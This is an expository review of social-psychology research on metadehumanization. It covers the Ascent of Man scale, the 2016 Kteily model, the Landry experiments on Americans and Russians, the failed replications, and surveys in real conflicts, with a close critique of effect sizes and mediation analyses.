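# Metadehumanization: how groups respond when they believe another group sees them as less than human

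## What metadehumanization is and how it is measured

Metadehumanization is the belief that another group regards one's own group as less than human. Social psychologists have studied it under that name since 2016, mostly among nations and peoples in conflict. They report that people who hold this belief tend to dehumanize the other group in return and to favour aggression against it. The theory applies whether or not the belief is true.

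In *Hated but still human*, Landry, Ihm and Schooler (2020) gave 158 Americans an invented article that looked like a Boston Globe story, under the headline "In Large Parts of Russian World, Americans Perceived as 'Animals'". It described a supposed United Nations survey in which most Russians thought of Americans as "sub-human". Another 158 people read an article of the same length whose headline ended "Americans Hated", in which a Russian claimed to be completely cold toward Americans and called them fat, lazy and ignorant. The remaining 148 read about Russia's geography, climate and wildlife.

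Dehumanization means regarding a person or group as less than fully human, while prejudice, as this research uses the word, means disliking them. People can easily hold one attitude without the other. A soldier may hate an enemy officer and still credit him with cunning, pride and a conscience, and a colonist may be fond of people he regards as overgrown children. Metadehumanization is the belief that another group sees one's own group as less than human, and metaprejudice is the belief that another group dislikes one's own. Someone who thinks the other side hates her people can still expect it to spare a prisoner or keep a truce, but she has less reason to expect either if she thinks it sees them as vermin.

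In practice the two beliefs overlap. In a pilot test, 100 people found the "Animals" and "Hated" articles about equally negative, so any difference in their effects should not be due to one being more negative. In the main experiment, Landry and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that Russians see Americans as subhuman. Agreement averaged 5.29 after the "Animals" article, 3.90 after the "Hated" article and 3.15 after the one on geography. The "Hated" article may have raised agreement because, as Landry and colleagues allow, words like "lazy" and "ignorant" may themselves suggest a lesser kind of human. Across all participants the two beliefs correlated at .44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and because of this overlap nearly every study has to separate them statistically.

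### The 2016 model

The concept and the first account of how it works come from Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau (2016), in *They see us as less than human*, who drew on ten studies with 3,440 participants. Their model is a chain:

> belief that they dehumanize us → threat to our identity → desire to reciprocate → dehumanization of them → support for aggression against them

The American with the newspaper bases part of her self-respect on being American, so a slur on Americans affects her too. Psychologists call this identity threat, the sense that the worth of a group one belongs to is under attack. A group's standing is relative to that of other groups, so she can restore her group's standing by lowering that of Russians, and she also wants to respond in kind. She then comes to see Russians as less than human, which is called reciprocal dehumanization. Harming them then troubles her less, and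 she becomes more willing to support sanctions, military action or torture.

The links rest on different kinds of evidence. The 2016 experiments tested the steps as far as dehumanization of the other group. As Landry and colleagues point out, those experiments did not check whether the articles also raised support for hostile policies, so the final step relied on surveys. The desire to reciprocate, in the middle of the chain, is also hard to measure. Landry and colleagues used two questions, one about wanting to respond negatively and one about wanting to respond positively. Once they had reversed one of them, the answers correlated at only .17, which is low for two questions about the same desire.

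The model joins two older lines of thought. In the 1970s Herbert Kelman and Albert Bandura argued that people normally restrain themselves from hurting others, but that this restraint weakens toward those they have placed outside the human community. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) recounts a 1975 experiment by Bandura and colleagues in which participants acting as "teachers" gave stronger electric shocks to "students" whom the experimenter had earlier described in dehumanizing terms. The first half of the chain comes from Henri Tajfel and John Turner's social identity theory, which holds that people draw self-esteem from the groups they belong to and defend it by comparing those groups with others. Both lines are largely about what the dehumanizer does, and the new question in 2016 was how the people being dehumanized respond.

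### The instruments

By the early 2010s, most psychologists who worked on dehumanization studied its subtle forms. They typically found that people, often without noticing, attribute emotions thought to be uniquely human, such as embarrassment, more to their own group than to others. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Conversation With Nour Kteily and Emile Bruneau*, the two researchers recall a 2013 conference where scholars discussed these subtle measures while people from marginalized groups described treatment that was quite overt. Kteily and Bruneau wanted a measure of blatant dehumanization, the open and conscious denial of a group's full humanity.

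On the Ascent scale, respondents see the "Ascent of Man" picture, a row of figures that runs from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to an upright modern human. In the version that Landry and colleagues used, the instructions include the sentence "Some people seem highly evolved whereas others seem no different than lower animals." Respondents then move a slider from 0 to 100 to show "how evolved you consider the average member of each group to be". In *The enemy as animal*, Bruneau and Kteily (2017) instead asked how "evolved and civilized" each group was, which invites respondents to think of culture as well as biology.

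Researchers score the answers in different ways, so raw scores from studies that use different methods are not comparable. Landry and colleagues reversed the rating, which gives a group placed at 75 a dehumanization score of 25. Bruneau and Kteily subtracted the rating of the other group from the rating of the respondent's own group. Someone who puts both groups at 60 therefore scores 40 by the first method and 0 by the second. Bruneau and Kteily reached similar conclusions with both methods in their own data, and Landry and colleagues adjusted statistically for how respondents rated their own group.

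Most of the other quantities come from ordinary questionnaires. These are the ones that Landry and colleagues used, several of them adapted from the 2016 studies:

| What it measures | What respondents rate | Form of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dehumanization | How "evolved" a group is (Ascent scale) | One slider, 0 to 100, reversed |
| Prejudice | How favourably they see a typical member ("feeling thermometer") | One slider, 0 to 100, reversed |
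| Metadehumanization | "Russians perceive Americans to be subhuman" | Five items, 1 to 7 |
| Metaprejudice | "Russians feel cold toward Americans" | Two items (seven in the experiment), 1 to 7 |
| Identity threat | Whether they find Russians' view of Americans threatening | Five items, 1 to 7 |
| Hostility | Support for limits on immigration, economic sanctions, military action | Eight items, 1 to 7 |

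The metadehumanization items are explicit. Kellogg Insight's *How Hateful Rhetoric Can Create a Vicious Cycle of Dehumanization* (2016) gives "Arabs think Americans are beasts" as another example, and contrasts it with "Arabs do not have positive attitudes towards Americans" for metaprejudice. Answers to the five items are highly consistent, with a reliability of .96 or .97 out of a possible 1, though this may mean that the items are all versions of the same question.

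Hostility items vary with the conflict. In their survey of Israelis during the 2014 Gaza war, Bruneau and Kteily included "I support hurting Palestinians in order to 'teach them a lesson'". Such items record what people endorse in a questionnaire, but a few studies come closer to measuring behavior. In one of the 2016 studies, according to Kellogg Insight, Americans could sign a petition urging Congress to examine military options against Iran. No study in this literature measures violence directly, and Landry and colleagues call their own survey method "a far cry" from the atrocities that prompted the research.

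The Ascent scale is quick, works in many cultures and lets people rate several groups at once. But Kteily and Bruneau acknowledge that its picture misrepresents how evolution works, that some respondents find the task uncomfortable, and that a single rating cannot show which human qualities the respondent is denying, so they also use lists of traits such as "savage", "barbaric" and "lacking in self-control". Other psychologists doubt that the usual evidence shows people viewing others as less than human at all. Over (2020) makes this case in *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis*.

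### Animals and machines

The psychologist Nick Haslam built a widely used model of dehumanization that distinguishes likening people to animals from likening them to machines. Animalistic dehumanization denies people the traits that set humans apart from animals, such as reasoning, refinement and civility. Mechanistic dehumanization treats people like robots or objects, denying them warmth and feeling, which are basic to human beings even if other animals share them. Researchers have applied the mechanistic idea to medicine, technology and the sexual objectification of women.

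The two forms can occur separately. Kteily and colleagues describe a study in which Anglo-Australians credited ethnic Chinese with less warmth and emotion than their own group but with more of the uniquely human traits. In another, Italians dehumanized Haitians only in the animalistic way and Japanese only in the mechanistic way, and each form was associated with less willingness to help that country's earthquake victims. Both forms can also occur within one conflict. The discussion in *Apology and Its Acceptance*, a study of reconciliation between groups, suggests that the side that suffers more harm tends to see the stronger side as unfeeling machines, while the stronger side tends to see the weaker as inferior to humans.

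The Ascent scale fits the animalistic form of dehumanization far better than the mechanistic form, because its bottom end is an ape and nothing on it represents a robot. A group that seemed brilliant and heartless could in principle be rated near the top, although Bruneau and Kteily report that people who see a group as "cold-hearted" also tend to rate it low on the scale. The metadehumanization items also lean toward the animalistic form, with words like "beasts" and "subhuman". An office worker who feels that management treats her as a piece of equipment might well disagree that management thinks she is a beast, and so score low on metadehumanization despite a real grievance.

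Most of the evidence concerns people who believe that others see them as animals. Being treated as a tool is closer to the mechanistic form, and whether the 2016 chain also holds there is a separate empirical question. This matters for any argument that applies these findings to AI, because people are far more likely to call an AI system a tool than an animal.

### Effect size and mediation

Two statistical ideas recur throughout this research. The first is the standardized effect size, d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. Suppose that 100 people read an article and then score 30 on average for dehumanization, while 100 who did not read it score 25, and that the standard deviation in both groups is 20. Then

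d = (30 − 25) / 20 = 0.25.

If the scores follow a bell curve, about 60 of the 100 readers score above the non-readers' average, compared with 50 if the article had no effect. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Because d has no units, researchers can use it to compare results from a slider that runs to 100 with results from a questionnaire that runs to 7.

The "Animals" article had a large effect on the belief it was meant to change. The gap between 5.29 and 3.15, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, gives a d of roughly 1.5. Small effects of that change in belief on attitudes are easy to miss. Landry and colleagues calculated that their 464 participants gave them an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.29, so they would usually have missed an effect of 0.1.

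Mediation analysis is the standard test of a chain like the 2016 model. Suppose an article raises hostility by 0.5 points on a 7-point scale and dehumanization by 10 points. Among people who read the same article, each extra point of dehumanization goes with 0.02 points more hostility. The indirect effect, which runs through dehumanization, is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 is the direct effect. To check whether the 0.2 could be due to chance, a computer randomly resamples the data thousands of times and recalculates the indirect effect each time. If the middle 95 percent of the results lie above zero, researchers call the indirect effect significant.

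Landry and colleagues surveyed 366 Americans about Russia and found that each additional point of metadehumanization was associated with 0.14 points more hostility, after adjusting for metaprejudice and political outlook. Of that 0.14, only 0.02 was an indirect effect through dehumanization of Russians, which was statistically significant despite its small size.

The arithmetic also doesn't prove the order of events. In the invented example, people were randomly assigned to read the article or not, so the article must have caused the rise in dehumanization and the rise in hostility. But their levels of dehumanization were not randomly assigned. The article may have made people angry, and anger may have raised both scores, in which case the sum would still be 0.2. Or people who already wanted sanctions may have rated the other group lower to justify themselves. In a survey, even the first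 step is uncertain, because nobody assigned the respondents their beliefs. Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau tested one reversal experimentally and found that leading Americans to dehumanize the other group more did not make them feel more dehumanized by it. To settle whether dehumanization causes hostility, an experimenter would have to change how people see the other group without changing their anger or dislike.

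## Experiments that tell people another group sees them as less than human

Surveys cannot show whether metadehumanization comes before or after dehumanization, so several teams have tried to induce metadehumanization in experiments. Each participant reads one of a few short texts, assigned at random. One text, usually made to look like a news story, reports that another group regards the participant's group as animals, and a control text covers an unrelated topic. Participants then rate the other group on the Ascent scale and answer questions about that group. At the end, the researchers explain that they invented the news.

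Because readers are assigned to stories at random, the groups should be much alike in politics, temperament and previous opinions. If those who read about being dehumanized then rate the other group lower than control readers do, by more than chance would explain, the story caused the gap. It is harder to tell which part of the story caused it. A report that Russians think of Americans as animals also implies that Russians dislike Americans, and it may make readers angry. It also brings up the comparison between people and animals shortly before readers rate groups on a slider with a picture that runs from ape to human. This could change their ratings even if their opinion of Russians stays the same.

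### The 2016 experiments

In Study 1a of *They see us as less than human*, Americans learned that Arabs blatantly dehumanize Americans, and in Study 1b they learned the same about Muslims. In both experiments, participants became more likely to dehumanize that group in return.

Study 1c tested the reverse direction, whether dehumanizing another group makes people feel dehumanized by it. This could happen through projection, the tendency to assume that others share one's attitudes. An American who thinks of Arabs as savages, for example, might assume that Arabs think the same of her. If projection were the main reason the two attitudes go together, the Americans whom Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau led to dehumanize the other group more should also have felt more dehumanized by it, but they did not.

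This null result is only weak evidence against projection, because the sample may have been too small to detect a real effect. Contempt held for decades may also affect someone's beliefs about the other side in ways that a single-session experiment cannot reproduce.

Study 7 in the 2016 paper examined how people's beliefs about another group's view of them affect how much they dehumanize that group. Some participants learned that the other group dehumanized them, and others learned that it saw them as fully human, a belief known as metahumanization. The two sets of participants differed in how much they dehumanized the other group. How threatened they felt in their identity and how much they wanted to reciprocate the other group's view of them statistically accounted for this difference.

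A gap between these two sets of readers could arise because one set came to think worse of the other group, because the other set came to think better of it, or both. The second explanation is plausible, since a humanizing report in Study 6 was enough to make Americans rate Muslims as more human. *Ameliorating War's Shadows*, on reconciliation after war, reports a wide gap from the same contrast, 5.56 against 3.30 on its measure of dehumanization, which either explanation could equally account for.

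### Being dehumanized compared with being hated

Landry and colleagues used their three articles about Russia to compare a report of being dehumanized with a report of being disliked, which none of the 2016 experiments had done. The subtitle of their paper states their conclusion, "Metadehumanization leads to greater hostility than metaprejudice". After reading, their 464 participants rated Russians, Americans and four other peoples on the Ascent scale. They then answered questions about dislike, hostility, identity threat and the desire to reciprocate. Next, they answered questions that checked whether the articles had changed their beliefs about how Russians see Americans, and finally questions about their views on social hierarchy.

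The table gives the average score after each article. The last two columns give the effect size d for each hostile article compared with the geography article, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Measure | "Animals" article | "Hated" article | Geography article | d, "Animals" | d, "Hated" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that Russians see Americans as subhuman (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 3.90 | 3.15 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
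| Belief that Russians dislike Americans (1 to 7) | 5.63 | 5.86 | 4.38 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Dehumanization of Russians (0 to 100) | 19.13 | 16.09 | 14.12 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Dislike of Russians (0 to 100) | 39.92 | 38.52 | 26.10 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Hostility toward Russians (1 to 7) | 3.48 | 3.27 | 3.20 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The "Animals" article raised dehumanization of Russians by 5 points, as their average rating on the slider fell from about 86 to about 81, still close to the human end. The standard deviation after this article, 24.39, is larger than the average dehumanization score. On a scale that cannot go below 0, this happens when most people score near 0 and a few score very high. So the 5-point rise may come from a minority who rated Russians much lower, while most readers' ratings did not change.

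The effects on dehumanization (d = 0.22) and hostility (d = 0.27) are smaller than the d of 0.29 that the sample could reliably detect. That figure is for a test across all three articles at once, and the equivalent for a comparison between two groups of about 150 readers is about 0.32. If the true effects were exactly this size, a simple comparison with the control group would be significant in only about half of such experiments for dehumanization and about two thirds for hostility. Significant results from experiments like these tend to overstate the true effect, because samples that happen to show a larger gap are more likely to reach significance.

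The results for dehumanization also depend on a statistical adjustment. Researchers usually call a difference significant if p, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, is below .05. Landry and colleagues adjusted for how participants rated Americans and found that the "Animals" readers dehumanized Russians more than the control readers did (p = .022) and more than the "Hated" readers did (p = .039). Without the adjustment, an ordinary test on the published figures gives p values of about .05 for the control comparison and about .2 for the "Hated" comparison. Adjusting for how people generally use the scale is reasonable, but participants rated Americans after reading the article, so the article may have changed that rating too.

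Hostility rose by 0.28 points on the 7-point scale, a statistically significant increase (p = .016). But even the "Animals" readers averaged 3.48, below the midpoint of 4, so on average they still disagreed with the hostile statements. The article made them somewhat less firm in rejecting sanctions, immigration limits and military action.

The claim that being dehumanized matters more than being hated depends on a direct comparison of the "Animals" and "Hated" readers, but the article's text does not test 3.48 against 3.27 and refers readers to an online supplement for differences between the conditions. The "Animals" readers were significantly more hostile than the control readers, and the "Hated" readers were not (p = .53). This does not establish that the "Animals" readers were more hostile than the "Hated" readers, because one group can differ significantly from the controls and the other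 not, even when the two groups differ little from each other.

An ordinary test on the published figures gives a p of about .06 for that gap, just short of significance. The adjusted gap is slightly larger, at 0.24, and a similar rough calculation gives a p of about .02. However, the adjusted analysis controls for participants' rating of Americans and for their views on social hierarchy, which they reported at the very end. Overall, the evidence somewhat supports the claim but is not conclusive.

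The "Animals" article raised the belief that Russians dislike Americans almost as much as the "Hated" article did (5.63 against 5.86), so its readers believed both that Russians hated them and that Russians saw them as less than human. Readers of "Hated" also believed that Russians hated them, but they believed less strongly that Russians saw them as less than human. Comparing "Animals" with the geography article therefore tests both beliefs together, and only the comparison with "Hated" comes close to isolating dehumanization. Landry and colleagues warn that they can't say which features of the articles mattered, and they credit this caution to Nour Kteily, one of the originators of the theory.

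They explain the difference in hostility by reciprocal dehumanization, which only the "Animals" article produced. Their mediation analysis gives this a smaller part than their conclusion suggests. These are its estimates, in points on the hostility scale:

| Route from article to hostility | "Animals" article | "Hated" article | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through dehumanization of Russians | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
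| Through dislike of Russians | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.09 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

For readers of the "Animals" article, dislike accounted for about twice as much of the effect as dehumanization did. Dehumanization accounted for 0.06 of the 0.24-point difference between the two articles. Dislike and dehumanization together left most of that difference unexplained, and the margins of error for the unexplained part include zero. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a report of being dehumanized raises hostility, but it gives little reason to think that reciprocal dehumanization is the main cause.

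### Taking the belief away

Landry, Schooler and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Explicit Blatant Dehumanization by Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions*, made the same contrast, but by weakening a belief that people already held. Their participants were American Democrats and Republicans, who greatly overestimate how much the other party dehumanizes and dislikes them. The researchers preregistered their experiments, recording their analysis plan before collecting the data. In the second experiment, some of the 920 partisans learned that each party sees the other as more human than the other side thinks, some learned that each party likes the other more than the other side thinks, and the rest read nothing.

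On a scale where 1 is roughly a standard deviation, the correction about dehumanization reduced dehumanization of the other party by 0.49 and the correction about dislike reduced it by 0.31, a significant difference (p = .011). The correction about dislike lowered dislike by about 14 points out of 100, and the correction about dehumanization lowered it by about 9. Each attitude fell most after the matching correction but also fell considerably after the other one, which suggests that the two beliefs are linked in people's minds even though a questionnaire can separate them.

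The researchers also measured two outcomes closer to hostility. One was the wish to keep members of the other party at a distance, for instance by not wanting one as their child's teacher. The correction about dehumanization reduced this by 4.5 points out of 100 (p = .06), and the correction about dislike reduced it by 5.3 points (p = .022). For this outcome, the researchers did compare the two corrections directly and found no significant difference (p = .72). Neither correction significantly changed the second outcome, willingness to harm the other party at the expense of democratic rules or the country.

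This result does not fit well with the claim that being dehumanized matters more than being hated, but it doesn't refute it. Rivals within one country may react differently from the citizens of two hostile states, and removing an exaggerated belief may not have the opposite effect of creating a new one. But the partisan experiment was preregistered, had about twice as many participants as the Russian one, and made the direct comparison. The experiments so far support the more modest claim that believing oneself dehumanized has a particular effect on dehumanization, but their results conflict on whether it also has a particular effect on hostility.

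One weakness of the design is that the control participants read nothing, while the others read about dehumanization and how researchers measure it. Some of the effect may therefore come from simply raising the topic. This could help explain the difference from the control group, but it explains the differences between the two corrections less well.

### Identity threat and the wish to retaliate

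The two motives in the 2016 model, identity threat and the desire to reciprocate, lead to different predictions about how people react when another group sees them favorably. People who reciprocate should return respect as readily as contempt, which fits the effect of the humanizing report in Study 6. Identity threat explains hostile reactions, but it explains less well why people would think better of a group that compliments them.

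Landry and colleagues tested whether the two motives operated in sequence in their Russian experiment, with the article raising identity threat, threat raising the wish to reciprocate, and that wish raising dehumanization. The path through both steps was significant for the "Animals" article but not for the "Hated" article. For the "Animals" article, it accounted for 0.95 points of dehumanization on the 100-point scale, about a fifth of the 5-point gap between "Animals" and control readers. Once the analysis included threat and reciprocity, the rest of the gap was no longer significant (p = .12), which Landry and colleagues take as strong support for the model.

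A small effect that barely reaches significance can lose it after minor changes to the analysis, so the loss of significance here doesn't show that threat and reciprocity fully explain the effect. Participants also rated Russians before answering the questions about threat and reciprocity, which is the reverse of the order the theory proposes. Someone who had just given Russians a low rating may have reported feeling threatened to make sense of that rating.

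The measures also overlap. Answers to the two questions about the desire to reciprocate were barely correlated, while the combined score correlated at .54 with identity threat, so it may have measured feeling threatened nearly as much as a wish to retaliate. When Landry and colleagues replaced dehumanization of Russians with dislike of them at the end of the chain, the same path was again significant. If threat and the wish to retaliate lead to dislike as well as dehumanization, they help explain why people turn against a group that insults them, but not why they see that group as less human.

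Study 7 of the 2016 paper supports the same two steps with the same kind of analysis. A stronger test would vary the threat itself, which neither experiment did. An experimenter could have some participants write about their country's achievements before reading the dehumanizing article, then check whether this protects their sense of standing and makes them less inclined to dehumanize in return.

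### Attempts to repeat the result

Landry and colleagues adapted their "Animals" article from Study 1b, so their experiment partly repeats the 2016 result with a new target. Other researchers have found less of an effect. *Meta-Humanization Reduces Prejudice, Even Under High Intergroup Threat* (Pavetich and Stathi, 2021) reports seven studies on relations between Muslims and non-Muslims in Canada and Britain. In the first, non-Muslim Canadians read an invented story about interviews with Muslims in five countries, including Saudi Arabia and Yemen. In one version, the interviewees described non-Muslim Canadians as "animals and brutes lacking in self-control and sophistication", and in another as dignified and civilized. Control participants read about a flower.

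Study 1b repeated the experiment in Britain. Study 2a replaced the story with the supposed results of a survey in which Muslims had rated people on the Ascent scale, placing themselves at 96 and non-Muslim Canadians at 40. Participants in all three studies then rated Muslims from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more human. The table shows the difference in ratings between participants who read the dehumanizing text and the control group, adjusted for how often participants had contact with Muslims.

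| Study | Participants | Difference in rating of Muslims | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 140 Canadians | −0.15 | −13.11 to 12.81 |
| 1b | 149 Britons | −4.99 | −16.37 to 6.39 |
| 2a | 158 Canadians | −5.03 | −11.88 to 1.82 |

None of these differences in readers' views of Muslims is significant, although the texts did affect how readers thought Muslims saw them. In Study 2a, readers of the dehumanizing results scored 1.62 out of 5 on a measure of feeling humanized by Muslims, against 4.41 for readers of the humanizing results.

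The studies were too small to rule out the effect that Landry and colleagues reported. With about 50 readers for each text, an experiment would detect a d of 0.22 only about one time in five. Ratings fell by 5 points in two of the three studies, the same as in the Russian experiment. A rough pooling of the three, with more weight on the more precise estimates, gives a fall of about 4 points, with an interval from a fall of 9.5 to a rise of 1. That is compatible with a small effect or none, but hard to reconcile with a large one.

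Study 1a also affects how to read Study 7 of the 2016 paper. The humanizing story raised the rating of Muslims by 18.74 points compared with the control group, while the dehumanizing story did not change it, so the whole gap between the two stories in that study came from people responding to respect. But Landry, Schooler and colleagues point out that the humanizing text failed to reduce dehumanization in four of the five studies that tested it. They suggest that Pavetich and Stathi's participants dehumanized Muslims too little to begin with for a humanizing text to reduce it much further. This cannot explain the null results for the dehumanizing text, since people who start low have plenty of room to dehumanize more.

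Another possibility is that some Canadian readers already assumed that many Muslims abroad looked down on them, so they learned nothing new from the dehumanizing text. Pavetich and Stathi asked only the readers of the two invented reports how Muslims saw them, not the control group, so we can't tell from their data how common that assumption was.

### Duration, behaviour and real treatment

All of these experiments that invent an insult measure reactions within minutes, because researchers have to tell deceived participants the truth before they leave, which removes the belief being studied. The experiments therefore can't show whether anger at a newspaper story would fade by the next morning or build up among people who read such stories every day. Landry, Schooler and colleagues were able to question people again a week later in another experiment because the corrections they used contain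 true information.

The outcomes are also ratings and stated opinions. Pavetich and Stathi came somewhat closer to measuring behaviour by asking participants how interested they would be in giving their contact details for an invented government programme that would pair Muslim and non-Muslim Canadians, but this is still a measure of intention. The experiments provide no way to estimate how a 5-point shift on a slider after reading an article would translate into actions such as refusing someone a job or voting for a war.

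Reading an article in an experiment is much milder than being treated as less than human. An American who reads about a survey of Russians may never have met a Russian, and none has insulted her to her face, searched her at a checkpoint or turned her away from a hospital. Experiences like these could provoke a much stronger response than an article does. They could also provoke a different one, since someone who depends on the people who humiliate her may have reason to hide her anger or may come to accept their view of her.

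Most participants were also members of a secure majority in a rich country. They had little cause to fear the people they read about, and an insult from a distant or less powerful group may be easier to answer with contempt than one from people who control one's livelihood. Research among people living through a conflict could test whether the same pattern holds when the other group is close and dangerous.

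## Surveys of people in real conflicts

Researchers can survey people who already believe that another group looks down on them. Respondents answer the metadehumanization items, rate the other group on the Ascent scale and say how far they support harsh treatment of it. The researchers then check whether people who feel more dehumanized also dehumanize more and favour harsher treatment. Respondents formed these beliefs over years, from news, family stories or personal contact. The surveys are therefore more realistic than an experiment with an invented insult in a newspaper article, but they are weaker evidence about causes.

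### The 2016 surveys

Five of the ten studies in *They see us as less than human* are surveys of people in real conflicts. In Study 2, Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau asked Americans about Arabs. Respondents who felt dehumanized by Arabs tended to dehumanize Arabs, and those who dehumanized Arabs tended to support aggressive policies such as torture. As the model predicts, feeling dehumanized had a significant indirect effect on support for these policies through dehumanization of Arabs. But dislike alone could produce the same pattern, because an American who dislikes Arabs may agree with almost any unflattering statement about them, including that they think Americans are beasts.

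Study 3 addressed part of this problem by measuring dislike and adjusting for it. It surveyed Hungarians about the Roma, a much poorer minority in the same country. Landry and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that Hungarians placed the Roma closer to the four-legged ancestor on the Ascent scale than to the modern human. The Americans who read about Russia in the previous section placed Russians above 80 out of 100, so the Hungarian survey covers far more severe contempt. After the adjustment for dislike, feeling dehumanized was still linked to dehumanizing the Roma, which was in turn linked to supporting aggression against them.

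In Study 4, Israelis answered questions about Palestinians, whom Israeli respondents have also placed in the lower half of the Ascent scale. This time the researchers adjusted for metaprejudice, the belief that Palestinians dislike Israelis. Feeling dehumanized was distinct from feeling disliked, and it still predicted dehumanizing Palestinians, which in turn predicted support for aggression. Of the five surveys, this one comes closest to a conflict in which the other group is near and dangerous, and it showed the same pattern as the American studies, which involved milder conflicts.

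In the days after the January 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, Study 5a surveyed Americans about ISIS, the jihadist group that then controlled parts of Iraq and Syria. The more respondents felt that ISIS dehumanized them, the more they dehumanized ISIS in return. According to Kellogg Insight, respondents who felt more dehumanized were also more likely to agree that "it is OK to use enhanced interrogation techniques" to stop ISIS's terrorism. "Enhanced interrogation" was the American government's term for methods that critics call torture.

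ISIS is an unusual case because, unlike Arabs or Roma, it is an armed organisation that people choose to join. Respondents who rate its members as barely evolved may be condemning the members' actions. They may also be right that ISIS despises them, since it publicly killed its enemies and celebrated doing so. The survey therefore shows that the pattern extends to a group with a record of atrocities, but it tells us little about how people respond to contempt from an ordinary population.

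Study 5b asked Americans about Iranians during the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. Respondents who felt more dehumanized by Iranians were more likely to sign a petition asking Congress to examine military options. Some people habitually choose the extreme ends of rating scales, which can by itself make answers to different questions correlate, but this habit would not make anyone sign a petition. Signing takes little effort, though, and asking Congress to examine military options is a much smaller step than voting for war.

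In Studies 5a and 5b, the researchers compared two parallel chains:

> feeling dehumanized → dehumanizing them → support for aggression
>
> feeling disliked → disliking them → support for aggression

Each belief about the other side was associated mainly with the matching attitude, and both attitudes were associated with aggression. Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau conclude that there is a path specific to dehumanization. This separation is the strongest feature of the 2016 surveys, because general ill will towards Iran would not obviously produce two separate chains.

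The wording of the questions could also explain this pattern. The metadehumanization items and the Ascent scale both compare people to animals, while the dislike items and the feeling thermometer both concern warmth and coldness. Some respondents find comparisons with animals offensive or silly and avoid them whatever the question, while others accept them readily. This difference would link the two dehumanization measures to each other more strongly than to the measures of dislike, even if neither belief affected the other. The petition result is harder to explain this way, because signing a petition doesn't involve comparing anyone to an animal.

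### Americans on Russians and Arabs

Before their experiment with the three articles, Landry and colleagues ran a survey to see whether the 2016 findings held for Arabs and to extend them to Russians. They recruited 384 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and gave each 50 cents. After removing those who failed an attention check or were not American citizens, they had 366 respondents. About 69 percent had a college degree, well above the share among American adults. The survey took place after the controversy over Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, when many Americans regarded Russia as a serious threat.

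Respondents rated how much they dehumanized and disliked several groups, including Russians and Arabs. They then answered the hostility questions about Russians and Arabs, and afterwards said how they thought each of the two saw Americans. In the table of main results, the first two rows are simple correlations. The other rows show how many more points of hostility, on the 7-point scale, are associated with each extra point of metadehumanization, after adjustment for metaprejudice, conservatism, support for social hierarchy and the respondents' rating of Americans. The 95 percent intervals are in brackets, and the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.

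| | Russians | Arabs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between metadehumanization and dehumanization | .36 | .31 |
| Correlation between metadehumanization and hostility | .39 | .44 |
| Hostility per point of metadehumanization | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.21) | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |
| Part that runs through dehumanization | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.04) | 0.01 (−0.003 to 0.03) |
| Part that runs through dislike | −0.002 (−0.02 to 0.02) | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) |
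| Part that runs through neither | 0.13 (0.06 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.003 to 0.12) |

The results for Russians match the predictions, although dehumanization accounts for only a small part of the link between metadehumanization and hostility. In the model, someone at the top of the metadehumanization scale is about 0.84 points more hostile than someone at the bottom, and dehumanization accounts for roughly 0.12 of those points.

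For Arabs, the path through dehumanization was not significant, so the prediction that came most directly from the 2016 surveys failed. Landry and colleagues still read the overall pattern as support for the theory, arguing that metadehumanization and dehumanization each predicted hostility on their own. This reading is generous, since the direct link between metadehumanization and hostility fell just short of significance for Arabs (p = .06). Under the theory, metadehumanization also leads to dehumanization, and the indirect path is the test of that.

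The failure does not refute the theory either. The interval for Arabs includes 0.02, the estimate for Russians, so the true effect could be the same in both cases but too small to detect reliably with 366 people. The result may also differ from the 2016 survey of Americans' views of Arabs because the two studies measured different outcomes. Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau asked about torture, while Landry and colleagues used a broader scale that included everyday social distance.

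The first step in the chain, from metadehumanization to dehumanization, is the weaker one. The steps are measured in standard deviations, so 0.2 means that people who are one standard deviation higher on the first measure are 0.2 standard deviations higher on the second. The step from dehumanization to hostility was 0.23 for Russians and 0.19 for Arabs, both highly significant, but the whole indirect effects were only 0.03 and 0.02. Since an indirect effect is its two steps multiplied together, dividing by the second gives a first step of about 0.13 for Russians and 0.1 for Arabs.

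The link between feeling dehumanized and dehumanizing the other group, which the theory added in 2016, is therefore the weak one. It was much stronger before the adjustments, when the two measures correlated at .36 and .31. Respondents' politics, views on hierarchy, rating of Americans or belief that the other group dislikes Americans accounted for most of that overlap. The adjustment could be too strict, because believing that a group dehumanizes one's own probably makes people think that it dislikes them too, so adjusting for perceived dislike removes some of the real effect of perceived dehumanization. But a reader who sees only the unadjusted correlations will overestimate how closely feeling dehumanized and dehumanizing go together.

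### Groups with less power

Americans, Hungarians and Israelis all hold more power than the groups they were asked about, but the main targets of dehumanization have historically been minorities and conquered peoples. Members of minorities often experience it directly from people with authority over them. In September 2015, police in the United States arrested Ahmed Mohamed, a 14-year-old who had brought a homemade clock to school. "It made me feel like I wasn't human," he said, according to Kellogg Insight. Nour Kteily and Emile Bruneau argued in the Washington Post that dehumanizing views of Muslims may have contributed to the overreaction.

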